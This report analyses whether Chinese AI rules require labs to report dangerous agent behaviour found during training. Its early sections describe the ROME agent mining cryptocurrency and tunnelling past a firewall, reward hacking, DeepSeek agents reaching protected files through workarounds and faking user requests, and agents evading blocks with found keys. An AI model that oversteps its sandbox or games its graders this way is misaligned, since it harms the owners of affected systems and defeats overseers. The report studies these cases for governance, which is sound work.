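# Whether Chinese regulation obliges AI labs to report dangerous agent behaviour found during training

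## Dangerous behaviour in training and what a duty to report it consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The attempts run inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it. Some agents have nonetheless cheated on their training tasks, reached machines outside the sandbox or attacked other companies' systems. They did so during the training stage, which covers everything before a developer offers the model to users, including internal testing and evaluation.

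China regulates AI services, algorithms, networks and data in some detail, but a heavily regulated developer does not necessarily have a duty to report dangerous behaviour in training. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority, unasked, about a particular event within a set time.

### The ROME incident

The fullest account of dangerous behaviour in training at a Chinese developer concerns ROME, an agent from research teams affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) describes ROME as an open-source model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at any moment, that plans and carries out coding tasks using terminal commands and other tools. The researchers reported the behaviour themselves, in a passage on safety data for training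 in section 3.1.4 of their technical paper.

The researchers wrote that their team met urgently early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe the internal network, others for traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first took this for an ordinary security problem, either a misconfigured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the reinforcement learning runs. They found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. According to the logs, the agent had started those steps itself. It had diverted graphics processors from its own training to mining, and had opened a connection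 to an outside machine of a kind that can let outsiders bypass the firewall.

The tasks did not require mining or outside connections, and none of the prompts had mentioned them. The researchers called the behaviour a side effect of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The Block suggested that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks, but the researchers' account does not establish that. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejects the idea of a conscious decision. This disagreement has limited bearing on a reporting duty, because an authority can define an event by what the agent did, whatever its motives.

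It is normal for a sandboxed agent to have some internet access, because agents need software packages from public collections and their sandboxes have to resemble real machines closely enough to run ordinary programs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab. The operator sets network rules for each sandbox and can open one public package collection while closing another. The paper also describes the agents' execution as untrustworthy. Because the sandbox's limits depend on these settings, a mistake in them could give an agent more access than intended.

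After the incident, the ROME team went through the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the problems into three categories: safety and security, controllability (staying within the limits that people set) and trustworthiness. It then assembled scenarios for each category and built a system for planting traps in otherwise harmless tasks, for example by steering an agent that is editing code towards altering protected system files. For later training, it wrote example solutions that avoid the traps. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the researchers placed tighter restrictions on the model. The researchers' own passage on the incident describes only the work on data and training, so the evidence for the tighter restrictions comes from press accounts.

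The paper appeared online on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science, and the team revised it in January. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed it until March 2026, when Alexander Long, head of the AI research firm Pluralis, posted the passage on X. Axios covered it on 7 March and The Block a day later. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) followed on 9 March.

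Neither these accounts nor the researchers' own mentions a report to any authority, but that does not prove that nobody made one. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions from Axios or The Block, nor did the lead author, Weixun Wang, answer The Block's, and a company that had reported privately to a regulator would have had little reason to say so in a technical paper. The public record shows only that the team disclosed the incident voluntarily, in a research publication, at a time of its own choosing. The passage omits much that an authority would want to know, including the date of the alerts, the amount of computing power lost and the owner of the outside machine.

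ROME misbehaved during reinforcement learning episodes on training servers, so a rule that applies only to released products would not have covered it. Live Science wrongly reported that the behaviour did not show up in the training stage and that the cloud firewall caught it instead. The researchers had said that their first warning came from the firewall rather than from the curves they use to track a model's progress.

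### Five elements of a reporting duty

A duty to report has five parts: who must report, which event triggers the duty, at which stage of a model's life it applies, to whom and how fast the report must go, and the penalty for not reporting. A rule can look strict on four of these and still leave out an incident like ROME because of the other one.

Chinese rules assign duties by role, and one company may have several roles. A provider is whoever offers a generative AI service to the public. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. A lab that has not yet launched anything is not a provider of the model it is training, but it may well be a network operator because it runs servers. The cloud company that hosts those servers, whose firewall raised the alarm in the ROME case, is also a network operator. In such a case, a duty on network operators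 could apply to the lab, the host or both, while a duty on providers might apply to neither.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining the event that triggers the duty. The trigger may be a technical event, such as unauthorised access to a network, a result, such as financial loss or a leak of personal data, or a risk. ROME's team had evidence of a technical event within hours of the firewall's alerts. It also had some evidence of financial loss, because the diverted processors cost money, and plenty of evidence of risk. A rule can also include a threshold that excludes small losses.

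The stage at which dangerous behaviour occurs is easy to overlook, partly because AI safety researchers have tended to study models already in use. *The Missing Half* (2026), a paper on harmful behaviour that emerges in training even though the training objective does not call for it, describes research on that stage as still thin. A legal text can limit itself to released services explicitly, in an article on scope, or through its definition of who must report. In the second case, a reader who looks only at the list of reportable events will think the duty is wider than it is.

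The fourth element is who must receive the report and how soon. A report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet and of AI services, is different from a report to the police or to an industry ministry. A time limit means little unless the rule also fixes when it starts. The ROME team first learned that something was wrong, then believed for a while that it had a configuration fault or a break-in, and only later identified its own agent as the cause. If the time limit runs from the discovery of a security event, it would have begun with the firewall's alerts, whatever their cause. If it runs from when the developer knows that an AI agent acted outside its limits, it would have begun only after the team had matched the logs, and a slow investigation would delay the deadline.

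Penalties range from a warning to large fines and the suspension of a business. They show how seriously a government takes a duty. In China, the type of document that imposes a duty limits the penalties for breaching it.

Several other obligations resemble a reporting duty without being one. Filing means submitting documents about an algorithm or a service to a regulator, usually around its launch, and accidents do not trigger it. A duty to answer an inspector's questions reveals an incident only if the inspector knows what to ask. A duty to keep logs preserves the evidence but does not require the developer to send it to anyone. Any of the three might eventually bring an incident like ROME to official attention, but none requires the developer to notify a regulator on its own initiative.

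### Hazard, near miss and incident

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a sandbox with an unguarded route to the internet. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent using that route to connect to a stranger's machine and doing no damage there. An incident is an event that did cause harm, such as the agent stealing the stranger's files.

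The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of press reports that uses two categories rather than three: incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. A near miss therefore counts as a hazard, as do conditions under which nothing has happened. The monitor's entry on ROME, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), shows how unreliable automatic sorting can be. The explanation of its label, which an AI system wrote, refers to incidents because of a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails and outages at a cloud company, and does not discuss ROME's conduct. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's content as its official view.

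Whether ROME caused harm or was a near miss depends on whose losses count. The mining used processors that the developer was paying for, and the researchers wrote of higher operating costs and of legal and reputational exposure. If the developer's own losses count, there was harm. No source describes damage to anyone else. If only harm to others counts, ROME was a near miss, and arguably a serious one, because an open connection to an unknown machine might have let somebody else into the cloud network.

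Legal definitions do not follow this scheme exactly. A statute may define a network disruption as an "incident" without proof that anyone was injured, or it may require deaths or heavy financial loss. The plain meanings of "near miss" and "incident" are useful for describing what happened, but not for determining what a company must report.

### Which Chinese norms bind, and how strongly

China governs AI through many kinds of document that differ greatly in legal force, though English-language commentary often calls them all "rules" or "regulations". The Legislation Law, as amended in 2023, ranks laws above administrative regulations and administrative regulations above departmental rules (Article 99). Standards come under a separate statute, the Standardization Law of 2017. Guidance and industry pledges have the least force, because neither creates a legal duty by itself.

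| Kind of norm | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; can create every kind of administrative penalty |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government | Binding; can create any administrative penalty short of detention |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binding; can create only warnings, public criticism and capped fines of its own |
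| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding; the penalties come from laws and regulations |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding |
| Guidance | Regulators, or committees such as TC260 | No penalty of its own |
| Industry pledge | Companies and associations | Reputation, or a contract if there is one |

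TC260 is the Chinese standards committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its work appears in two rows because it drafts formal national standards and also publishes technical guidance under its own name. A draft in any row is not binding.

A legal instrument's rank limits the duties and penalties it can create. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule cannot add to the duties of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. The CAC therefore needs such a basis to create a reporting duty for AI training. How specific the basis must be is debatable, and a broad article in a cybersecurity law might be enough. Under Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, if no higher-ranking instrument sets a penalty, a departmental rule can create only a warning, a notice of criticism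 or a fine up to a ceiling set by the State Council. Article 16 bars documents ranking below rules from creating any penalties.

An instruction to report incidents in a recommended standard therefore does not bind developers as the same sentence in a law would. In practice the difference can be smaller, because a regulator that decides whether a service may launch can expect applicants to meet the standard, and few companies will want to dispute its legal status while their application is pending. But this pressure comes from the regulator's power over the launch, so it is weakest when no launch is in sight, as with a model still in training.

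### Four cases

Whether Chinese law covers dangerous behaviour in training depends on the behaviour, so it helps to apply each rule to the same four sets of facts. These differ in whether anything outside the developer's own systems was affected and whether the model was already available to the public.

**Case 1: cheating without outside effect.** A model learns in training to cheat its grader, the program or model that scores its attempts, and to hide the cheating, but affects nothing outside the company. Such cheating is common and is called reward hacking. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that scores only stand in for what developers want, as passing a set of tests stands in for working code, so a model can find a way to score well without doing the job. If the trick works during training, the model is trained to repeat it.

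Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, that the Chinese company DeepSeek found agents getting answers through unintended channels, such as searching the platform's management files for leftovers. After engineers restricted access, some agents rearranged how data blocks were assigned to files to try to read protected content through a different file. Stan (2026) adds in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* that agents in DeepSeek's training system tried to fake user requests. DeepSeek thinks no single mechanism prevents all of this, and it watches for new tricks and closes the gaps as models change.

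Case 1 is a hazard more than a near miss. Huang and colleagues put the load on a single production unit of DeepSeek's platform at about 3 million sandboxes a day. If even a tiny fraction of those sessions involved cheating, a duty to report each instance would give the regulator more reports than it could handle. A workable rule would have to be limited to something rarer, such as deliberate concealment or cheating that persists after the developer has tried to remove it. The boundary of Case 1 is also unclear. According to Liu, the trick with the data blocks could damage infrastructure that other tasks shared, so behaviour classed as having "no outside effect" may still cause damage.

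**Case 2** is the ROME incident as it happened. During reinforcement learning, an agent probes an internal network, mines cryptocurrency on its developer's processors and opens a connection to an outside machine. The developer loses some computing power, and no outsider is known to have been harmed. The developer investigates, changes its training and publishes a paper months later.

Stan writes that ROME reached an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. The Reuters review that Stan summarises, published by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Its reporters examined more than 200 documents and spoke to a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. Both statements can be true if "escape" means that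 an agent moves itself elsewhere and keeps running there. ROME opened a connection from a machine its developer controlled, but nothing indicates that it moved itself through that connection. Case 2 is a good test of the law because the behaviour was far more serious than poor results in a training log but far less serious than an attack on a third party.

**Case 3: a break-in at another company.** An agent still in training or internal testing gets into another company's systems without permission. This has happened in the United States, where OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

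There is no public record of a comparable break-in by a Chinese developer's agent. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters in September 2026 that Chinese developers might have to make further advances before they met such cases. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was less sure, and told Reuters that "incidents might not be publicly reported". Without a known reporting duty, outsiders cannot tell who is right. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, said on 1 September that escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", according to AsiaOne. Wang did not say whether the companies concerned were American or Chinese.

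The nearest Chinese parallel came a few weeks later. On 14 October 2026, a research group called Swarmchasers reported that agents on infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud had repeatedly tried to extract information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), the agents were looking for information such as the usual entrances of parks and zoos. When Amap blocked their routine requests, they routed others through third-party websites and used access keys they had found in public code. Swarmchasers counted 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, and saw no breach of Amap's main defences against bots.

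Tencent acknowledged the behaviour two days after the report. It said that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, that its own Hunyuan models were not the source, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. The episode falls short of case 3. Tencent ran the agents but had not developed the models inside them, so a duty on "the developer" and a duty on "whoever operates the agent" would have applied to different firms. The public learned of the behaviour from outside researchers, and the Straits Times mentions no report to a regulator.

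**Case 4: the same behaviour after release.** An agent does what the agents in case 2 or case 3 did, but its model is already available to the public. This changes the developer's legal position, because a company that offers the model as a service is now a provider and has users whom the agent could harm. A rule that covers case 4 but not cases 2 and 3 depends on whether the model has been released rather than on how dangerous the behaviour is.

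Allegations of roughly this kind already exist. The Canadian AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that, during a security test, one of Alibaba's Qwen models had attempted to transfer data to a Beijing storage server belonging to Alibaba Cloud, although the model's reasoning indicated that it would not. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) carried the claim without a response from Alibaba, so it remains one firm's account of a rival's product. The facts are firmer in the case of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, but the case fits the pattern less closely. Stan reports that Z.ai disabled features of its coding tool after the tool had sent users' code to overseas servers without their consent. The fault may have been in the software around the model, and a regulator would first have to establish whether an agent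 had misbehaved or the product had worked as designed.

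## Services offered to the public: the interim generative AI measures

According to two publications from 2025, China requires AI incidents to be reported. Both rely on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a departmental rule that the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and that took effect on 15 August. The reporting duty in the Measures applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public and covers illegal content and users who break the law.

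### Whom the Measures bind

Article 2 of the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), sets the scope of the Measures in three paragraphs. The first covers the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The second leaves news publishing, film-making, artistic creation and similar activities to any separate rules the state has made for them. The third excludes cases where industry bodies, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies, professional bodies and similar organisations research, develop or apply generative AI technology but have not offered a generative AI service to the mainland public.

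Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide services, including through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Technology aimed only at users outside China is exempt, according to China Briefing's *China's Interim Measures to Regulate Generative AI Services* (2023).

The exclusion for research was a late addition. The CAC's April 2023 draft covered both developing and using generative AI products to serve the public. A comparison of the two versions by the law firm Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the final text dropped the word for development (研发) from the opening paragraph. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023), by the firm's lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin, attributes the substantial revisions to public feedback. The Chinese version of their article,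 *平衡与发展* (2023), adds that the exclusion greatly lightens the compliance burden while a model is in development. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* similarly describes regulators as wanting to support the technology. The government's published answers to journalists, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, describe the measures as regulating generative AI services and repeat the exclusion.

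The gap at the training stage is therefore not an oversight. The drafters had development in the text and took it out.

The interim measures kept some rules on training. Under Article 7, a provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve the quality of its training data. Article 8 requires a provider that labels data during research and development to write clear labelling rules, check samples and train the labellers. Article 4 calls for measures against discrimination in the design of algorithms, the choice of training data and the optimisation of models. These articles cover what goes into a model and bias in its outputs, but none covers what an agent does on the training servers, and none requires a report.

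### What a provider must report

Article 14 contains the reporting duties. A provider that finds illegal content must promptly deal with it, for example by stopping its generation or transmission, or by removing it. The provider must then correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the relevant authorities.

Under the article's second paragraph, a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activities must warn that user, limit functions, or suspend or end the service, as the law and the service agreement allow. It must also keep the relevant records and, again, report the matter.

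Article 14 sets no deadline for either report. The word "promptly" (及时) appears only in the first paragraph, where it most naturally applies to the steps against the content rather than to the report. The article also does not name a recipient. The CAC is the obvious recipient, but Article 16 divides oversight among at least eight departments, from the police to the press regulator.

Article 21 of the measures leaves most penalties to the Cybersecurity Law and three other statutes. Where laws and regulations provide no penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the breach. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which is a threat mainly to companies whose models already have paying users.

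Article 4 indicates what the drafters meant by illegal content. It lists incitement to subvert the state or split the country, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, false or harmful information, and other material that laws and regulations prohibit. These are all things people read, watch or listen to, so an agent that opens a connection through a firewall has not produced illegal content in this sense.

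A lawyer could argue for a broad reading of the paragraph on the grounds that agents act by writing text. Every command that ROME ran was text generated by a model, the list of outputs in Article 2 is open-ended, and malicious code might well be content that some law prohibits. The drafting history counts slightly against this reading, because the April draft named code among the outputs of generative AI and the final definition does not. A stronger objection is that an intrusion is usually illegal because of the act itself, since the same command can be routine maintenance on one machine and a break-in on another. The remedies in Article 14 do not suit such an act, because deleting text will not close a connection that an agent has already opened or recover the computing power it used.

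The paragraph on users is even harder to apply to agent behaviour found during training. Article 22 defines a user as an organisation or individual that uses a generative AI service to generate content, and an agent is neither. During training there may be no user. Nobody had asked ROME to mine cryptocurrency, so nobody was using a service for an illegal purpose.

China's rules are not unusual in this respect. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. It notes that a model with tools can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. According to the paper, existing policies often do not directly address who should monitor such a model or step in.

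### The parallel duty for deep synthesis

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, an earlier departmental rule in force since 10 January 2023, contain a similar duty. Article 23 defines deep synthesis broadly enough to include text generation and question-answering, so the Provisions cover ordinary chatbots as well as deepfakes.

Under Article 10 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), a provider that finds illegal or harmful information must deal with it, keep records, promptly report to the cyberspace authorities and other competent departments, and act against the users concerned. Under Article 11, if someone has used the service to make or spread false information, the provider must counter the rumour, keep records and report to the same authorities.

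The reporting duty in Article 10 of the deep synthesis provisions is somewhat firmer than the one in the Measures. "Promptly" clearly applies to the report, "harmful" is wider than "illegal", and the recipient is named. The English translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) mistakenly gives the recipient as the telecommunications department, but the Chinese text has 网信部门, the cyberspace authorities. Neither duty has a deadline in hours or days, and both are triggered by information.

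The Provisions do not expressly exclude research, but they apply only to the use of deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services (Article 2), and a lab training a model on closed servers is not providing one. They also distinguish providers from "technical supporters", the organisations and individuals that supply technology for a deep synthesis service. Supporters must keep training data secure, review their algorithms periodically and cooperate with inspectors (Articles 14, 15 and 21). The reporting clauses apply only to providers, so a lab that only supplies a model for someone else's app may have no duty to report under these Provisions, even when the app's operator does.

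Article 7 requires providers to have an emergency response system, among other management systems. It does not define an emergency or require providers to report one to anyone outside the company.

### Inspections and the duty to answer

Regulators can learn more by inspecting a service, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to cooperate. On request, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and it must give the inspectors the technical and data support they need. AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translates 规模 ("scale") as "models", which makes the list seem more relevant to a model's behaviour than it is.

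The clause on technical and data support is broad enough that an official who had read about ROME in the press could reasonably use it to ask a provider for logs, at least if the logs were relevant to the service under inspection. But the official would have to ask first. A lab with no public service could reply that Article 19 does not apply to it.

Under Article 21 of the deep synthesis provisions, authorities who find that a service carries a relatively large information security risk can also require the provider or its technical supporters to suspend user registration or other functions and fix the problem. This power, too, depends on the authorities finding the risk themselves. Article 17 of the Measures requires security assessments and algorithm filings for services that can influence public opinion (Library of Congress, 2023). These give the state information without an inspection,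 but they are not incident reports.

### The claim that China already mandates incident reporting

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, wrote that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard of leading developers from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, made a similar claim. Its indicator on serious incident reporting credited DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) with operating under several regulations that require incident reports, "often under short timeframes". It gave Article 14 of the Measures and the deep synthesis provisions as examples.

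For the claim to hold for dangerous behaviour in training, four premises have to be true:

1. The leading Chinese labs are providers under these rules.
2. Providers must report certain events to the authorities without waiting for a request.
3. Those events are AI incidents in the sense that matters for safety.
4. The duty applies while a model is still in training.

The first premise is true of any lab with a public chatbot or API in mainland China, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. The second is also true, and it distinguishes Chinese regulation from a regime that relies on voluntary disclosure.

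The interim measures require providers to report only some serious AI incidents. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, which includes near misses. The Future of Life Institute indicator covers large-scale misuse, near misses, scheming by AI models, and capabilities with severe implications for national security. Article 14 of the measures overlaps with that list mainly where users misuse a service. It does not require providers to report scheming or near misses as such, but it does require a report when a chatbot produces banned political material for a single user, which few safety researchers would call a serious incident.

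Both publications are more careful in their details than in their general claims. Wei and Heim put "illegal content" in quotation marks when they describe what Chinese companies must report, and they discuss incident reporting as a tool for governing models after deployment. The July index states that it excludes rules on cybersecurity and data security. Its "short timeframes" must come from those rules, because the two rules it lists set no fixed deadline.

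The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) corrected much of this. It describes Article 14 as "not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events" and as a reporting system for "information-integrity compliance". Its executive summary still credits Chinese firms with "binding requirements for content labeling and incident reporting", and counts these among the reasons for their stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. Someone who reads only the summary will think the duty is much wider than it is.

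The fourth premise is false for a lab that has not offered a service, because Article 2 excludes its work, and doubtful for a lab that already runs one. Even if the CAC deleted the research exclusion, that would not be enough to establish the claim, because the third premise is also false for an agent's own conduct. ROME's mining, for example, would still not be illegal content or a user's crime.

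China requires public AI services to report some events, but these two rules do not support the claim that a Chinese lab must report an agent that escapes its sandbox in training.

### Labs on the edge of the exclusion

A leading developer normally sells the public access to one model while it trains the next. Such a company is plainly a provider, but it is less clear whether its duties as a provider extend to the unreleased model.

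The exclusion in Article 2 could apply either to whole organisations or to each technology separately. On the first reading, it covers only companies and institutes that have not offered a service to the public, so a company with a public chatbot would lose the exclusion for all its work. The Chinese wording permits this reading, because its grammatical subject is the institution and nothing in the sentence requires the service and the research to involve the same model. On the second reading, a model stays outside the Measures until the company offers that model to the public. 段 and colleagues describe the exclusion in this second way, as covering the development and use of technology that nobody has offered to the mainland public as a service.

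The second reading fits the rest of the Measures better. Articles 7 and 8, which extend to training, are in the chapter on developing and governing the technology, while Article 14 is in the next chapter, on standards for services. The first reading would also have the strange result that a company must report illegal content every time its safety testers deliberately get an unreleased model to produce it. However, the Measures do not expressly settle the point, and a regulator who preferred the first reading would have some text to rely on. That reading would require reports of illegal content from the unreleased model, but not of the model's attempts to leave its sandbox.

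Article 2 excludes applying the technology as well as developing it, and both 段 and colleagues and China Briefing read this as exempting models that only staff use. A lab could therefore let thousands of agents work on its own code for months, with access to its internal network, without becoming a provider of the model that runs them. This is a safety concern because such agents may have more access than the ones in training, and the lab would still have no duty to report under Article 14.

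The Measures do not define "the public", set a minimum number of users or mention testing by invitation. A closed beta that admits anyone who joins a waiting list looks like a service to the public, while a trial by twenty contractors under a confidentiality agreement does not. Article 22 includes access through an API, so dealing only with companies does not exempt a lab if those companies build public apps on its model. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a pilot with one corporate client that uses the model internally.

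A developer that only publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run it on their own machines, is probably not a provider. Article 22's definition refers to using the technology to provide a service, and a download by itself generates no content, though the phrase "and other means" in the definition leaves some room for argument. If another company hosts the model for the public, that company is the provider and owes any report under Article 14. The developer would have no such duty, even though it has the training logs and the host does not.

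### The four cases

| Case | Do the Measures apply? | Is there anything to report under Article 14? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheating in training, no outside effect | No, unless a regulator extends an existing provider's duties to its training | No |
| 2. The ROME incident | As in case 1 | No |
| 3. A break-in by an agent in training | As in case 1 | No, on the ordinary reading |
| 4. The same conduct after release | Yes, if the developer offers the model as a service to the mainland public | Only if a user has broken the law or the agent's output is itself illegal content |

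In case 1, hiding a cheat from a grader breaks no rule about content. In case 2, Alibaba's public AI services could make it a provider on the broader reading of Article 2, if ROME's research teams and those services belong to the same legal entity. Even if Alibaba were a provider, the answer would be the same, because the firewall's alerts concerned network traffic rather than content.

Case 3 shows that the seriousness of an event has little bearing on the duty to report it under Article 14. If an agent in training copied another company's customer records, the developer would have to report this under Article 14 only if it could fairly describe the agent's output as illegal content. The victim could go to the police, but only the service's users have the right to complain to regulators under Article 18, and the victim may not be one.

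If Tencent reached the models it was evaluating through public APIs, it was itself a user of each provider's service, since Article 22 counts organisations as users. A provider that noticed the attempts on Alibaba's map service might then have had to consider whether Tencent was using its service for illegal activities. Whether or not the attempts were illegal, the example shows that Article 14 can apply indirectly to an agent's conduct when one company runs the agent and another supplies the model as a service.

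In case 4, whether the provider must report depends on whether the user asked for the harm. If a user tells a released agent to break into a company and the provider finds out, the provider must restrict the user, keep the records and report. If the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of a competitor's prices, and the agent broke in on its own initiative, the user has not used the service for an illegal purpose. The provider would then have to report only if the agent had also generated illegal content, which a strict regulator might find in the agent's code.

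## Filing before release: the algorithm registry and security assessments

Before a Chinese lab releases a chatbot, it usually has to send the CAC documents about its algorithm, training data and safety tests. These filings give the regulator far more detail about how a company built its model than reports of illegal content do. But they mostly cover the content a finished service produces, so an incident like ROME could easily go unmentioned.

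### The algorithm registry

The departmental rule behind the registry, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 2 of the rule covers algorithms that generate or synthesise content, as well as recommendation feeds. The online filing system opened the same day the rule took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

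Article 24 requires a filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", but the provisions do not define the phrase. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao take the definition from separate CAC rules on security assessments. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming, mini-programs and similar features, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to act. The lawyers advise companies to read this definition broadly. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including APIs open to users.

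Some companies that have no duty to report illegal content must also file. Han Kun noted in an April 2026 overview that technical supporters of deep synthesis services must file if the service has these attributes. A lab that only supplies the model for another company's app may therefore have to file.

Article 24 requires companies to file within ten working days after the service starts, so on paper they can launch first. The CAC then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, or to reject an incomplete one with reasons (Article 25). Practice is stricter. Pi and colleagues describe filing as a condition of market access and deployment without a number as illegal, and they report that some app stores require a number before listing a new app. An early example of such pressure, recorded by Han Kun, came on 31 July 2023, when a leading app store operator announced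 the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, saying they lacked the necessary permits.

A guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains the procedure. The company first files information about itself. Once officials approve that, it enters details of the algorithm and the product that uses it. It also uploads a letter of commitment, a statement of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

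The self-assessment report is the most substantial of these documents. The CAC provides seven templates for different types of algorithm. Two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve users directly and one for technical supporters. According to Pi and colleagues, both generative AI templates cover risk mitigation, users' rights, model security and data security, and the one for direct providers adds online content management. The full filing also describes data sources, the model's architecture and the algorithm's logic.

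The public can learn from the register that a company has filed, but not what it told the regulator about risks. The CAC publishes batches of approved filings as Word documents that list each algorithm's name, category, owner, product, purpose and number. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and nearly 88% of the entries concerned generative AI.

### The separate filing for generative AI

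Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI services with the same public opinion attributes to undergo a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. In practice, the CAC has used this article to create a second procedure, often called large-model filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as "dual filing", in which providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office.

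The Guangzhou guide describes the second procedure as follows:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its materials according to the form and the points for assessment.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the materials and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's safety. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
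6. The central CAC repeats the document review and carries out its own technical review. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number.

The filing materials include the security assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The company must also provide test accounts with and without its additional content filters, so officials can see how the model answers without them.

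This procedure is called a filing but is much closer to a licence. Pi and colleagues point out that the in-person part, with its repeated consultations and tests, has no explicit legal basis. Apps that only call an already filed model go through a lighter procedure called registration, for which Guangzhou requires no security assessment report. In *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), Beijing's cyberspace office treats registration as permission to go online.

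By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, as MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

### What the national standard tests

Companies preparing a security assessment use GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard on the basic safety of generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a full translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

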